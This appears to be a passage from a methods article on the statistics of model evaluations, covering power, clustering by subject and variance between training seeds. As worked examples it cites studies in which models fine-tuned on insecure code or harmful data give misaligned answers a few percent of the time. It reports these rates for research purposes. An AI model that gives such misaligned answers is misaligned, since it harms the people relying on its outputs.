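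Kotawala calls a pair unresolved if the benchmark is too small to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. Four of the nine pairs are unresolved when the questions are treated as independent, and six are unresolved when they are clustered by subject. An unresolved gap can still be statistically significant. For example, the fourth and fifth models differ by 6.6 points, which is about 2.6 standard errors after clustering, but the criterion requires 2.8. For the fifth and sixth models, an exact test that treats the questions as independent gives a p-value of 0.00006, and applying the design effect of 6.7 would raise it to about 0.12.

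More questions on the same subjects would not always help. Detecting the gap between the fourth and fifth models requires 432 independent questions, but at an ICC of 0.036, questions from 14 subjects can never be equivalent to more than about 390 independent ones, however many each subject contains. The 13,621 questions that Kotawala calculates for this pair would therefore have to include new subjects.

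Whether to cluster by subject depends on the claim. A new edition of MMLU-Pro would presumably cover the same 14 subjects, so the count of four unresolved pairs applies to a claim about scores on that benchmark. The count of six applies to a claim that one model is better across subjects in general, for which 14 subjects are a small sample. Kotawala presents the analysis as a sensitivity check, and the result varies with the grouping. Splitting each subject in half gives five unresolved pairs, and grouping questions by difficulty gives nine. The difficulty groups seem hard to justify as clusters because he formed them from the scores of the models being compared.

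### Comparing training methods

Resampling prompts treats the trained models as fixed, which is right for choosing between two released models. But researchers who fine-tune models usually want to compare training methods, and retraining the same model with a different random seed gives a somewhat different rate.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) measured the variation between training runs for one condition by repeating the same training five times. The model refused between 13% and 16% of 100 harmful prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. For a single refusal rate, this is small compared with the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, which is about 3.5 points. But pairing by prompt does not remove the variation between runs, so it can be the largest source of uncertainty in a paired difference.

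Suppose the hypothetical models A and B came from two training methods, with one run of each, and each method's rate would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The standard error of the difference would rise from 0.93 to $\sqrt{0.93^2+2\times1.1^2}$, or 1.8 points, and the ratio of the difference to its standard error would fall from 3.0 to 1.5. With only one run per method, the evaluator could not estimate this extra variance from the data.

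Some papers report uncertainty from the choice of problems separately from variation between training seeds. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) averages each problem's results over training seeds before resampling problems. It states that the resulting intervals leave out variation between seeds, and it also gives the result for each seed. The difference between its two training conditions was positive in all 15 combinations of model and seed, which is more convincing than a narrow interval from a single run.

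Training runs can be paired as well as prompts. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compares two ways of merging separately trained additions to a model. Each method's score on one benchmark varied by 3.0 to 3.3 points across three training seeds, but the difference between the methods within a seed had a standard deviation of only 0.40 points. The difference varied less because both methods merged the same trained components within each seed. Using the same seed number for two separate training runs would not necessarily have this effect.

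Nadaf instead includes both sources in one interval, adding a term for training seeds to a bootstrap over prompts. If the two conditions have $S_A$ and $S_B$ independent training runs and the standard deviation between runs is $s$, the simplest form of such a correction is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{difference}) = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{prompts}}+s^2\left(\frac{1}{S_A}+\frac{1}{S_B}\right).$$

Nadaf pools the estimate of $s$ over several conditions, because some had only one run, and adapts the term to the models in each comparison. One comparison is between training on harmful data from four domains (three seeds) and training on a matching mixture of benign data (two seeds). The harmful mixture raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 13.0 units more than the benign mixture did, with an interval of 8.5 to 17.5. Pooling assumes that retraining adds about the same amount of variation in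 every condition, and two or three runs per condition are too few to check this.

The measure in that comparison is computed directly from the model's probabilities, so its differences between seeds contain no sampling noise, but differences in observed behavior rates do. In another of Nadaf's experiments, three models trained on insecure code with different seeds gave misaligned answers 5.25%, 4.25% and 2.25% of the time, in 400 answers each. The standard deviation of these rates is 1.5 percentage points, and sampling noise alone could explain up to about one point. Adding the full observed spread to a prompt-clustered variance would count that noise twice, so an evaluator should first subtract the part of the spread that comes from sampling completions.
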